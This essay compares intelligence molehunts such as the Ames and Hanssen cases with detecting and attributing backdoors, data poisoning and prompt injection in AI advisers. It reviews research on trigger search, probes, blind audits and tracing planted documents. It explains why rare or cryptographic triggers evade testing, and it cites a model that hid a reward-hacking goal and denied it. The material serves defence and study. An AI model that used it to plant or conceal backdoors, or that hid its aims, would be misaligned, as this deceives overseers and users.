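Prompt injection is much easier to manage. An attacker can test a hidden instruction on a commercial assistant, revise it, and plant a better version the same day. If the rival's plans change, the attacker can write a new instruction. But he depends on the developer, who can also change the assistant daily. After Microsoft repaired the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot, an attacker relying on it would have learned at most that it had stopped working.

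He still doesn't see what the official saw. A test on a commercial assistant shows him that the instruction can work, but not whether the headquarters' search program retrieved the page or whether a staff officer left the slanted sentence in the briefing. Ana Montes could have answered such questions from her own desk. MI5 got its answers by reading German radio traffic. A service that wanted such feedback on an AI attack would need another source inside the rival government, and if that source was a well-placed official, the service might reasonably ask him to mislead his government as well.

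### Leaving a discovered trigger in place

MI5 and Havana both benefited from finding an enemy's spies and keeping them at work. It seems to be an open question whether a defender could do the same with a trigger, and the reasoning below is not based on a known case.

The defender would give officials a clean model and keep the poisoned one on an isolated system. With a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues built, the defender could put invented files on that system and let the attacker's script run. The attacker would see a connection from what looked like a government machine and might spend months studying false documents. This is fairly close to running a double agent, because the defender controls what the attacker's channel sends back to him.

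A backdoor that only slants advice gives the defender much less opportunity to deceive the attacker. It sends no reports back, so the defender can't fill them with false information. The attacker can judge his success only by watching what the defender does, so to keep him deceived, the defender's leaders would have to act as if they had believed the false advice. They might fake something minor, such as a statement to the press, but they would hardly leave a port undefended to hide that they had found the backdoor.

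The defender also learns less from a trigger than from a double agent. The CIA's questions kept Havana informed of American interests as they changed, whereas a trigger planted years ago reveals only what its owner cared about then. A trigger that uses a rare string is a partial exception, because someone has to send the string. If the defender sets an alarm on it, its appearance in an email would show which office the attacker is interested in, and when. An alarm on an ordinary string would not show this, because the defender's own staff type it.

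Keeping the poisoned model is risky because it may have other triggers besides the one already found. The developer may also have sold the same version to hospitals, banks and allied governments. Warning them would probably alert the attacker, but staying silent would leave them exposed. A turned spy poses less of this problem because he works in one place and his new handlers can read what he sends.

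The attacker might not trust the material a backdoor gave him. Moscow grew suspicious of five real spies because they produced too much, and a backdoor that kept delivering excellent material from a defence ministry could look just as suspicious.

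## Finding the corrupted source: molehunts and backdoor detection

A government has to find a spy or a backdoor before it can turn the spy or isolate the model. Molehunts, in which an organisation searches for an unknown spy among its own members, have often taken years and harmed loyal people. The search for backdoors in language models is much newer, and nearly all the evidence comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves.

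### How spies come to light

The best leads tend to come from inside the service that runs the spy. In August 1985 Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel, defected to the United States, and his information led to Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer who had betrayed secrets to Moscow. But a defector can identify only the spies he has heard about. Nothing suggests that Yurchenko knew about Aldrich Ames, one of three CIA officers picked to question him. Ames told the KGB everything Yurchenko said, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. From 1987 the CIA and FBI also tried to recruit Soviet officers who might know about a spy in Washington, with little success before Ames's arrest.

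Money leaves traces if the spy spends it. Ames bought a house for $540,000 without a mortgage. Robert Hanssen hid his payments at home in a gym bag, which sometimes held $100,000, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. He put other large sums into a savings account under his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. He didn't live lavishly in front of his colleagues, and the FBI never asked him to fill in a financial disclosure form.

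Surveillance usually comes late, because no service can follow all its employees. It is most useful for collecting evidence against someone already under suspicion.

Chance can also expose a spy, but only if someone acts on the discovery. In 1981 Hanssen's wife found him in their basement reading a message from Soviet military intelligence. By his own account, he confessed to a priest, who told him he need not turn himself in. In August 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer, and he told a supervisor in Chicago. The supervisor dismissed the report, and Hanssen remained free for another ten years. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General blamed the dismissal partly on the FBI's lack of any procedure for passing on suspicions about an agent.

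### The hunt for Ames

By autumn 1986 the CIA knew that the Soviet authorities had arrested or executed many of its sources. It assigned four people to find out why. Its managers wanted experienced operations officers and did not ask for anyone trained in investigations or finance. They also kept the team small to avoid alerting a possible spy. The team studied the lost cases for common features but never drew up a formal list of suspects.

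A spy was only one possible explanation for the losses. The KGB might have broken into the CIA's communications, or CIA officers might have been careless. Howard, who had left the agency in 1983, could explain some of the losses. By mid-1988 the CIA had concluded that the KGB had caught 16 recruited sources, of whom Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more. The team also spent several months in 1987 investigating whether Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard, had let the KGB into the American embassy in Moscow, but he had not.

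The KGB encouraged these other explanations. It spread word among its own officers that Howard was mainly to blame. It had an arrested source contact someone in the United States as if nothing had happened. In June 1988 a KGB officer gave the CIA information suggesting that poor technique had exposed five of the sources Ames had betrayed, and analysts spent much of the next two years on this story. The CIA had suspected since late 1986 that such stories might be part of a pattern. But according to the Senate committee, recognising a story as false did not bring investigators closer to concluding that the KGB was protecting a spy.

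After losing two important Soviet sources, the FBI formed a six-person task force, which found that as many as 250 people in the Washington field office alone had probably known about the sources. The task force did not check any of those people for unreported Soviet contacts or sudden wealth. In September 1987 it reported that it had found no evidence of a current spy in the FBI, but did not mention how little it had investigated.

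#### The tip about the money

In November 1989 a CIA employee who knew Ames well told counterintelligence officers that Ames was living beyond his means. The employee also knew that the family of Ames's wife, Rosario, was not rich enough to explain his spending, and that Ames had known about the lost cases. The CIA's only investigator for such matters soon found three suspicious transactions totaling about $50,000. He then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work.

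When he came back, his superiors gave him other leads. In August 1990 a defector described a CIA officer with expensive tastes whom the KGB had supposedly recruited in the 1970s. Checking this took more than a year, and the lead proved unreliable. In July 1991 an officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that Rosario's family was well known and financially stable. This seemed to confirm Ames's cover story. After Ames also passed a polygraph test, the CIA put the inquiry on hold.

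The investigator had earlier spent about a year looking into another colleague, who worked in the same division as Ames, had trouble with polygraph tests and also spent more than they earned. The extra money turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance, but the CIA still removed this person from sensitive operations. The discovery of a legitimate inheritance probably made the same explanation easier to accept for Ames.

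#### Two polygraph tests

A polygraph records bodily reactions, such as heart rate, while an examiner asks questions. Ames took a routine test in May 1986, a year after he started spying, and reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He explained that he worked on Soviet operations and worried about being approached in Rome, his next post. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him, describing him as "bright [and] direct". FBI specialists who looked at the charts in 1993 thought that the CIA had never resolved this reaction and that Ames had also reacted to questions about disclosing secrets.

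During a polygraph in April 1991, Ames reacted to a question about hiding contacts with foreigners. The examiner ended the session as incomplete, and Ames passed with a different examiner four days later. A CIA background investigation completed on the day of the first session included a colleague's remark that he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, but the examiner did not have the results. Neither examiner asked detailed questions about his house or his cash, because the CIA wanted the test to look routine.

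Ames had expected such questions and had a notarised letter ready that described the house as a gift from his mother-in-law. The KGB had simply advised him to relax for the polygraph. Several current and former examiners later said the tests were invalid because friendly examiners had given him no reason to fear detection.

#### Deposits after lunch

In 1991 the CIA and FBI finally formed a joint team to look for individual suspects. It identified 198 CIA employees who had access to the lost cases and gave priority to 29 of them. The CIA members relied partly on personal impressions of colleagues, while the FBI members looked mostly at access. Ames was on everyone's list, though some members suspected other people more. A CIA officer abroad also briefly diverted the team with a story about a long-serving KGB spy. He had probably invented it to help his career or make money.

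The best evidence came in August 1992, when a CIA member of the team compared Ames's bank records with the dates of his 1985 and 1986 meetings with Chuvakhin, the Soviet diplomat. Ames had usually made a large cash deposit on the next business day after a meeting.

*A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 1997) found that both sets of records existed by 1987 or 1988, and that only about 40 CIA employees, including Ames, had broad access to the lost cases. It concluded that Ames would have come under suspicion if the two agencies had worked together in 1987 and checked those 40 people's finances and Soviet contacts. He went undetected for at least four more years because nobody asked his bank for his records.

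Even then the team waited to finish its report, and the FBI did not open a full investigation until 1993. It tapped Ames's telephone, put a tracking device in his car and searched his rubbish, where it found a torn note about a meeting in Bogotá. On 13 October agents found a chalk mark on a mailbox that he used to signal the Russians. They never caught him meeting a Russian officer, but they arrested him on 21 February 1994 because he was about to travel to Moscow on CIA business.

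### Suspecting the wrong people

The CIA's slowness was partly a reaction to an earlier hunt. James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974. He had been a friend of Kim Philby and became convinced that the KGB had a spy in the CIA as well. According to the Senate committee, he suspected almost every Soviet source the agency recruited and every officer who recruited one.

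Much of the hunt relied on claims by Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961. He said that a KGB spy codenamed Sasha had served in Germany and had a surname beginning with K. This seemed to fit Peter Karlow, a CIA officer who had worked in Germany and whose family name had once been Klibansky. The CIA forced Karlow out in 1963, although investigators had found no proof against him, and compensated him more than twenty years later. Golitsyn's description could have fitted many people, and the hunt never established that any CIA staff officer was Sasha.

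Angleton's methods also made it hard to end an investigation. If a defector cleared a suspect, Angleton could suspect the defector of being a KGB plant. A suspect's successes could count against him too, since the KGB might have arranged them.

The Senate committee concluded that the reaction against Angleton weakened counterintelligence for years. Officers avoided the work because promotions came from recruiting sources, and they were too quick to dismiss the possibility that a colleague was a spy. Angleton had damaged the careers of innocent officers, which made it harder to look for a real spy when one appeared in 1985.

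#### Brian Kelley and Robert Hanssen

After Ames's arrest, the FBI saw that he did not account for all the losses. One unexplained case was the leak about its investigation of State Department official Felix Bloch. The FBI settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who had worked on the Bloch case, as its main suspect.

Agents secretly searched Kelley's house and found a hand-drawn map of a park with times written on it. The map showed his jogging route, but they thought it marked places to leave documents for the Russians. Kelley passed a polygraph. The FBI then sent a man with a foreign accent to his door to warn him that he was in danger and offer him an escape plan, and Kelley reported the visit the next day. Investigators took his clean behaviour as a sign that he was a skilful spy. In August 1999 they accused him directly. The CIA put him on leave for well over a year, and agents questioned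 members of his family.

In its review of the Hanssen case, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into an FBI employee, although it had evidence pointing to its own staff. That evidence included signs that the spy had betrayed FBI sources and operations. The FBI's report to the Justice Department appeared to seek Kelley's prosecution and left out important weaknesses in the evidence. Some senior FBI managers doubted that Kelley was the spy but deferred to the investigators.

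Hanssen could follow all this on the FBI's computer system. In the spring of 1999 he came across files about the hunt, and within a day he had Kelley's name. He later said he had wanted to warn the Russians and "save" the man suspected in his place. He also searched the system for his own name and address. The system recorded searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only if somebody had made an allegation. The FBI never gave him a polygraph test in 25 years, although Ames's results give reason to doubt that one would have caught him.

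A source in the rival service resolved the case. In 2000 the FBI obtained material from a KGB file on the spy, reportedly for $7 million. Investigators expected to hear Kelley on a recording in the material, but some of them recognised Hanssen's voice. The FBI offered Hanssen a promotion at headquarters, where it could watch him, and arrested him in February 2001. It later exonerated Kelley.

### The arithmetic of screening

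These hunts began with evidence that somebody was a spy. Screening an entire workforce without such evidence is much harder, because almost everyone tested is innocent. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. The examiner can set the test to fail people readily or only when their reactions are strong.

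| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the sensitive setting, the test catches 80% of the spies and wrongly flags 16% of the other 9,990 people, or about 1,600. Before the test, the odds that a particular employee is a spy are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. A spy is five times as likely as an innocent person to fail (80% against 16%), so failing raises the odds to 5 to 999, which is still only about one chance in 200.

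The strict setting spares most innocent people but misses eight of the ten spies. An agency has to choose between investigating or harming hundreds of loyal people for each spy it finds and letting most of the spies continue.

The example also makes an optimistic assumption about the polygraph's accuracy. It uses an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person 90% of the time. The National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory results, mostly from experiments with mock crimes. It is easier to test whether someone stole a particular envelope than whether he has ever disclosed a secret. The council expected accuracy in real screening to be lower still, and warned that trained spies might know how to alter their reactions.

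It accepted that the polygraph might deter some people from spying and get others to admit things, but concluded that federal agencies should not rely on the test to find spies among their staff.

#### Narrowing the list

The same test becomes more useful if investigators first find out who could have done it. About 40 CIA employees had broad access to the cases Ames betrayed. If one of them was a spy, the odds against any particular person were 39 to 1. Failing the sensitive test would change those odds to 39 to 5, or about an 11% chance that the person was the spy. That justifies checking the person's bank records, but not accusing them. Most of the improvement over 0.5% comes from the access list, which requires only good files.

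The US Energy Department gives its employees polygraph tests because some of them work with nuclear secrets. Its screening programme shrank from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At the 16% rate, that would cut the number of innocent people who fail from roughly 3,200 to between 320 and 400. The smaller programme can catch spies only if they are among the employees it still tests.

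A pass can mislead investigators too. On the sensitive setting, a pass would lower the chance that a given person among the 40 is the spy from 2.5% to about 0.6%. On the strict setting, where most spies pass, it would lower that chance only to about 2%. If an agency fails very few of its staff, its test is probably closer to the strict setting, so a pass is very weak evidence of loyalty. The CIA investigators became less suspicious of Ames after he passed in 1991, although they still had no good explanation for his money.

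### Testing a model for a trigger

Testers can question a language model as often as they like, so they might try to find a backdoor by sending the model huge numbers of ordinary requests and looking for strange answers. This works badly if the trigger is rare. If it appears in one prompt in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including it at least once (1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^1,000,000). To have a 50% chance, the testers would need about 693 million tests.

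A rich government might pay for that many, but the attacker can make the trigger rarer at no cost by making it longer. There are about a billion billion ten-character strings drawn from a set of 64 characters. Even if the testers hit on the trigger, it may not work. The rare string that Hu and colleagues planted in their largest model produced the harmful command in only 1.8% of attempts. At that rate, the million tests would have about one chance in 56,000 of revealing the backdoor.

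A trigger that appears in ordinary prompts is much easier to find. If it appeared in one prompt in 10,000, a million test prompts would include it about 100 times. The attacker therefore has to choose between a trigger that officials will type in their normal work and one that testers are unlikely to type by accident.

Testers also have to recognise the bad answer, which is hard if the backdoor only slants advice. Earlier experiments found slants of about three percentage points after post-training. To have an 80% chance of noticing a shift from 51% to 54%, testers would need about 4,300 independent answers from the suspect model and as many from a clean one. Collecting that many answers is easy with a model but would have been impossible with a human spy such as Ana Montes. Testers rarely have a clean copy for comparison, though, and a difference would not show that anyone had caused it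 deliberately.

#### ToxScreen

Testers can search more systematically if they know what behaviour they are worried about. To test this, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. A trigger makes each model comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, turn negative in tone, or speak badly of a particular person. The searcher has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and does not know whether it has been poisoned.

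Three of the methods tested start with a meaningless string and change it step by step, using the model's gradients to find changes that make the unwanted behaviour more likely. None recovered the planted trigger. Instead they found jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. The search stops at the first string that produces a harmful answer, and many strings besides the attacker's trigger can produce one.

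A simpler method did better. The team took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, and tested each candidate on roughly 150 prompts. Whenever the backdoor worked well, the real trigger's success rate stood out.

This is less encouraging than it sounds, because the researchers had included the actual trigger in the list of candidates. In practice, a tester could try every token in a model's vocabulary one at a time, and one of the planted triggers was the short word "pls". But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion pairs and a million billion triplets. Testing each pair with 150 prompts would require 1.5 trillion answers. A tester needs to shorten the list first, as the CIA did when it narrowed its search from its whole staff to the people with access.

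Long lists also bring back the base-rate problem. If one harmless token in a thousand looked like a trigger by chance, a list of 24,000 would produce 24 false alarms even in a clean model. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared their results with those from clean models trained in the same way, but a buyer would not normally have such models.

One of their backdoors is closer to what an intelligence service would want. The model gave negative answers about a famous person whenever a prompt concerned him, even if it did not name him. In their example, a question about Tesla's factories produced an answer criticising the owner's erratic management. A tester has no trigger word to find, so he would have to think of asking about that person and then decide whether the criticism was unfair.

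### Looking inside the model

A model's weights and internal calculations may reveal the backdoor even if its answers don't. The methods below need more access than a customer usually gets from a company that runs the model on its own computers.

Microsoft researchers tried to solve the shortlist problem in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). Models often memorise poisoned examples, because the examples repeat something unusual. The researchers' scanner prompts the model to reproduce text from its training, then tests whether short strings from that text affect the model as a trigger would, for example by drawing an unusual amount of its attention or making its output much more predictable. The scanner requires no advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, and it recovered working triggers from a range of poisoned models.

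The scanner needs the model's files, so an office could use it on an open-weight model such as Nemotron but would have to rely on the supplier to scan a closed one. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed output, and has much less to detect when a planted opinion is worded differently each time. An attacker who varied his documents might also leave less memorised text to extract, although he would still have to repeat the trigger.

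Other researchers look for signs of tampering in the weights. One approach measures curvature, which is how sharply a model's errors change when its weights change slightly. Earlier work found that poisoned models could have abnormal curvature compared with a matched clean model. Hughes and colleagues used a similar analysis to separate real triggers from jailbreaks, because the two seemed to work differently inside the model, and this substantially reduced the number of false triggers. They also found that some poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak or had odd results on tests of truthfulness. These signs are reasons to investigate a model further, as unexplained cash would be in a molehunt, but careless training could presumably cause them too.

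#### Probes

A probe is a small program trained to read a model's internal activations, the numbers the model calculates while it processes text. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic researchers built probes for models like those in the *Sleeper Agents* study, using pairs of general statements about whether the model was doing something dangerous. Without needing examples of the real trigger, the probes almost perfectly separated prompts that activated the backdoor from prompts that did not, scoring above 0.99 on the same kind of index as the polygraph's.

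This is well above the polygraph's median of 0.86 in laboratory tests, but the models were easy subjects. Researchers had trained them to behave in two sharply different ways, and the difference may have been unusually clear inside them. Nobody knows whether a slight bias picked up from web pages would look dangerous.

A probe also gives no warning until the trigger appears. It can help protect a model in daily use, where it might stop an answer before an official reads it, but it cannot show before deployment that a model has no backdoor.

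#### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Anthropic ran one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The model's hidden aim was to exploit known quirks in the automated grader that scored its answers during training, and it tended to deny this when asked.

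Three of the four teams discovered the aim, and all three had the weights and training data. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. This suggests that access to the files is as important here as it was in the hunt for Ames. However, the hidden aim affected many of the model's ordinary answers, which gave the teams more to notice than a backdoor triggered by one rare string would. The organisers had also told them to look for something concerning, while a ministry would not know whether there was anything to find.

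### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some backdoors may be undetectable in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that trains a model for a customer and secretly wants to control the model's decisions. The paper's proofs concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject.

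One of their constructions uses digital signatures, codes that show a message came from the holder of a secret key. The company adds a hidden signature check to the model. It can then slightly alter an application so that it carries a valid signature, which makes the model reverse its decision. A customer who can only submit applications can't find such an input in any practical amount of time, because that would require forging a signature. Even someone who sees a few altered applications can't make new ones. But a customer who examines the model's workings might see the signature check.

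Another construction withstands even that inspection. Some simple models start with a set of random numbers and learn only how to combine them. The company draws these numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern, and anyone who knows the pattern can change the model's decisions. An inspector who doesn't know it has no efficient way to tell the model from an honestly trained one, even after examining every weight and all the training data.

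The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve, as cryptography already does, and that the attacker controls the training process, including its random numbers for the second construction. Someone who only posts web pages does not have that control. The second proof also covers particular simple models rather than language models. Draguns and colleagues (2024) later designed cryptographic backdoors for language models that a tester should not be able to trigger even with the weights, but they built the backdoors directly into the weights, which an outsider could not do.

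The result therefore has little bearing on whether a defender can find poison from the public web. It does mean that no general scanner can guarantee a model from an untrusted supplier is clean. A ministry worried about a recruited engineer at its supplier would need to test the finished model and also check how the supplier trained it and who could change it.

### Comparing the two searches

Investigators delayed asking Ames about his money because they feared alerting him. Testers don't have this problem with a model, because they can make a thousand copies, give each a different set of questions and delete them afterwards. They can also inspect the model's internals without a warrant. If they wrongly suspect it, they lose the use of a software product for a while, but nobody loses a career or has his family questioned. They can therefore use a sensitive test that produces many false alarms,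 as long as they have a second, more accurate test for the models it flags. According to the National Research Council, the polygraph has no such follow-up test.

Repeating a test helps only if the results are somewhat independent. Asking a model the same 150 questions again will mostly produce the same false alarm, just as passing a second polygraph added little to the evidence from Ames's first.

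Molehunters could draw on evidence that model testers lack, such as a spy's bank account, travel history and colleagues who noticed unexplained spending. Asking a poisoned model to confess is useless because it has no memory of how its weights were formed, and it doesn't get nervous when questioned. Testers may also have no reason to start looking. The CIA had unmistakable evidence in 1986 that something was wrong because its sources were being executed, but a slanted briefing from a model may leave no sign of a problem.

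Records can make up for some of this. If an office keeps the questions, answers and model versions behind its assessments, investigators can compare the assessments that proved wrong, much as the joint team compared its lost cases. They might find that the errors involve one country or began with one version of the model. The Ames hunt shows that lining up the dates early makes a big difference, and that records don't help until someone is assigned to read them.

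The people who planted the backdoor have bank accounts, colleagues and files. A service that poisons a rival's model has to write down the trigger somewhere so that its own officers can use it. The FBI failed to find Hanssen by studying the CIA, and identified him after buying part of his file from a Russian source. Recruiting someone who knows the trigger may likewise be quicker than searching the model's weights for a well-made backdoor.

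## Working out who was behind it

A government that finds a corrupted source can stop trusting it, but before responding it also has to know whether someone corrupted the source deliberately and, if so, which state was responsible. Investigators tend to answer these two questions in a different order for spies than for AI advisers.

In a molehunt, investigators can often guess the sponsor early. Only Moscow could have arrested and executed the CIA's Soviet sources in the mid-1980s, so the CIA knew who had received the secrets years before it settled on Aldrich Ames. With an AI adviser, officials may learn within hours which system gave a false answer but not know whether anyone caused it. Officials were in that position after the false report about the Chinese ship.

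Both kinds of case have exceptions. The CIA spent years unsure that it had a spy at all. The FBI knew the sponsor but still accused the wrong man, Brian Kelley. When the authorities catch a serviceman trying to sell documents, they identify the spy before they know who, if anyone, was buying. An AI case can also begin with the sponsor. Leaked plans showed that the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor, wanted to "train" six AI platforms, but they didn't show whether any platform had absorbed its material.

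How easily investigators can attribute an attack probably depends more on the attacker's aim than on whether the source is human. Moscow gave itself away by acting on stolen names. An attack like EchoLeak has to send its stolen data to a server, which investigators can try to trace. A spy who only slants his advice leaves no such trail, and neither does a planted page that only changes a summary. Influence should therefore be harder to attribute than theft, whether the source is a person or an AI.

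### What ties a spy to a foreign service

Showing that an official leaked secrets is easier than showing which state he worked for. Investigators look for meetings with foreign officers, unexplained money, secret messages, files from the rival service and a confession. Most of this evidence is ambiguous on its own. Ames's lunches with a Soviet diplomat and his cash deposits meant little until investigators compared the dates.

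The case against Ana Montes relied mainly on messages. According to the FBI's affidavit, filed when it arrested her in September 2001, agents had secretly searched her apartment that May, found a shortwave radio and copied her laptop's hard drive. They recovered deleted text that included 150 groups of five digits. In February 1999, a woman speaking Spanish had read the same numbers in the same order on a shortwave broadcast. The FBI knew from an earlier case in Florida that Cuban intelligence sent coded orders to its spies this way. The laptop also held instructions for handling such messages, and agents later watched Montes use public telephones to send codes to a pager.

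The affidavit could connect a Pentagon analyst to Havana without evidence of a payment because she had a coded Cuban message on her laptop. The message was much harder to explain innocently than a shortwave radio, which plenty of people own.

Prosecutors often accept a conviction for less than they suspect the spy did. To prove espionage under American law, they generally have to show that the defendant gave or tried to give defence secrets to a foreign power, knowing that this could harm the United States or help the other country. A trial may force the government to reveal those secrets, or the source who exposed the spy. A guilty plea avoids this, and the government can demand the spy's cooperation as part of the deal, as it did with Montes.

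It is simpler to prove that somebody worked for a foreign government without notifying the attorney general, because this offence doesn't require a stolen secret. Manuel Rocha, a former American ambassador to Bolivia, pleaded guilty to that charge and a related conspiracy charge in 2024 and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. An FBI officer posing as his new Cuban contact had recorded him talking about his decades of work for Cuba. The charge suits influence cases because an adviser can slant his advice without ever handing over a document. A conviction would show whom he worked for, but not whether he changed any decision.

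Rocha mistakenly thought he was talking to a Cuban agent. A hostile service can use the same trick, known as a false flag, to recruit an official who would help only some other country. If the authorities caught the official, he might sincerely name the wrong country in his confession.

### Tracing an answer back to training data

Investigators cannot find out who taught a model something by asking it, so they have to work backwards from a bad answer to the data that caused it. The ideal test of a suspect document is to train the model again without it and measure how much less likely the bad answer becomes, which is the document's influence. Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document, so researchers estimate influence. A common method compares the small change to the weights that training on the document would cause with the small change that would make the bad answer more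 likely. The more closely these changes point in the same direction, the more influence the document probably had.

This requires the weights and the training data, which a government rarely has for a commercial model. It can also miss poison that takes many documents to work. In the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents planted a backdoor, but 100 did not. Removing one of the 250 would probably have changed very little, so each document might have looked harmless.

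In 2022, Shan and colleagues proposed a way to search for groups of poisoned training examples. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as sorting training examples into clusters and discarding the clean ones until the poisoned examples remain. The method was designed to explain why a neural network had misclassified an input, which is a much narrower problem than explaining a slanted briefing.

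### Tracing planted documents

Investigators have a better chance when the adviser looked something up, because the document is still separate from the model. RAGOrigin, the system in *Who Taught the Lie?*, starts with a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It then works as follows:

1. It ranks every text in the retrieval corpus by how closely it matches the question and divides the ranking into batches of five. The model answers the question from each batch in turn. The search stops once half the batches have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. If five planted texts fill the first batch and the second is clean, only ten texts remain under suspicion.
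2. It gives each suspect text three scores: how well its embedding matches the question's, how easily a second model can predict the question from the text, and how likely the text makes the wrong answer. It puts the scores on a common scale and averages them.
3. It splits the texts into two groups by average score and labels the higher group as poisoned.

The first two scores correspond to the retrieval condition a planted document must meet, and the third to the generation condition. An attacker's text that scored badly on all three would probably not work.

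The table compares four methods on one set of questions. One attack planted false answers, and the other made the adviser refuse to answer.

| Method | False answers: harmless texts flagged | False answers: planted texts missed | Refusals: harmless texts flagged | Refusals: planted texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGOrigin | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RAGForensics | 5% | 0% | 2% | 79% |
| Shan and colleagues' method, adapted | 48% | 1% | 19% | 0% |
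| ContextCite | 28% | 33% | 32% | 32% |

RAGForensics comes from *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. It uses a language model to judge which texts are poisoned, and instructions inside the planted texts misled that model. ContextCite is a general tool for finding the passages behind an answer. The comparison puts Shan and colleagues' method at a disadvantage because the team had to adapt it for a different task.

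RAGOrigin did almost as well on a corpus of 16.7 million texts, and also when users reworded the attacker's question. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a powerful machine and cost less than a tenth of a cent. The results are excellent, but the researchers had planted the poisoned texts themselves, and most of the questions had short answers that were clearly right or wrong. If an adviser leaves one report out of a summary, investigators have no false sentence to trace.

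Investigators also need access to the poisoned text, but a hostile service could put a false story on the web, wait for an adviser to read it and then delete it. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) proposes logging everything the adviser retrieves and uses as it answers. If somebody later raises an alarm, investigators can search the log and narrow the cause to a passage within a document. The log only helps if the office was keeping it before the attack.

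### Telling an attack from a mistake

RAGOrigin assumes that an attack took place. To test that assumption, Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the retrieved documents probably didn't cause it. This check recognised 97% of ordinary errors. The team did not report how often it would mistake a real attack for an ordinary error.

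The check has a more serious weakness for a government. It can rule out the retrieval corpus as the source of a falsehood, but it can't rule out tampering with the model. A model that learned the falsehood from poisoned training data would repeat it even without the documents, so an investigator could mistake the poisoning for an innocent error.

RAGOrigin measures only how closely a text matches the question and whether it caused the wrong answer. An honest report with a wrong date could score high on both, so a high score doesn't show that anyone lied. To tell a lie from an error, investigators have to find out who wrote the text and what the writer knew.

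They also have to be able to trust whoever reported the answer. An attacker could report true answers as false so that the system flags genuine documents as poisoned and removes them. The researchers therefore recommend that a person check each case. A recruited source in the ministry would be well placed to file such false reports.

### How VIGINUM traced the Pravda network

Investigators who find a planted page learn only where the adviser read the falsehood. The Pravda sites copy their articles from elsewhere, so the author, the site's operator and whoever is paying for the operation may be three different parties. The investigation that identified the operator began in France, before researchers warned about chatbots.

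VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, started with one site, pravda-fr.com. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes how the agency found four sister sites with the same design, page code and server address in Russia. It then connected them to 41 sites named after Ukrainian towns, which used the same icon and had addresses in the same block. The investigators tested the 255 possible addresses in that block and confirmed where the French site was really running. They had "a high degree of confidence" that the two groups shared one infrastructure. They then followed the addresses further and found 147 older sites, bringing the total to 193.

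Bad translations suggested that a Russian speaker ran the system. An article copied from the Russian news agency TASS referred to Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, as "the Column".

VIGINUM identified the operator from archived copies of the sites. Some copies from 2016 onwards carried the logo of TigerWeb, a web company in Simferopol in Russian-occupied Crimea, beside the Russian words for "development and technical support". Older copies gave an email address belonging to Yevgeny Shevchenko, whom company records list as TigerWeb's head. He or someone acting for him had removed the logo and the address by the time VIGINUM looked. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, confirmed the link in *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025). It found the logo on two archived sites and an online review by a client who had ordered a Crimean news site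 from TigerWeb.

VIGINUM could not say whom TigerWeb was working for. It noticed similarities with Inforos, a group of websites that the United States says Russian military intelligence runs. For instance, both networks created few sites between late 2013 and late 2018 and then expanded. VIGINUM treated a connection as a hypothesis and suggested that TigerWeb might be a contractor for an unidentified operator.

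In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Shevchenko and TigerWeb, according to the EEAS, its diplomatic service. A draft of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2025) lists Shevchenko for supporting "actions and policies attributable to the Government of the Russian Federation" but names no ministry or intelligence service behind him. The entry for another man, Aleksey Shavrov, is much more specific, identifying him as a military intelligence officer who told an associate what to place in European media and paid for the results. There is still no public evidence of that kind about who gives the orders in the Pravda case.

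### Degrees of confidence

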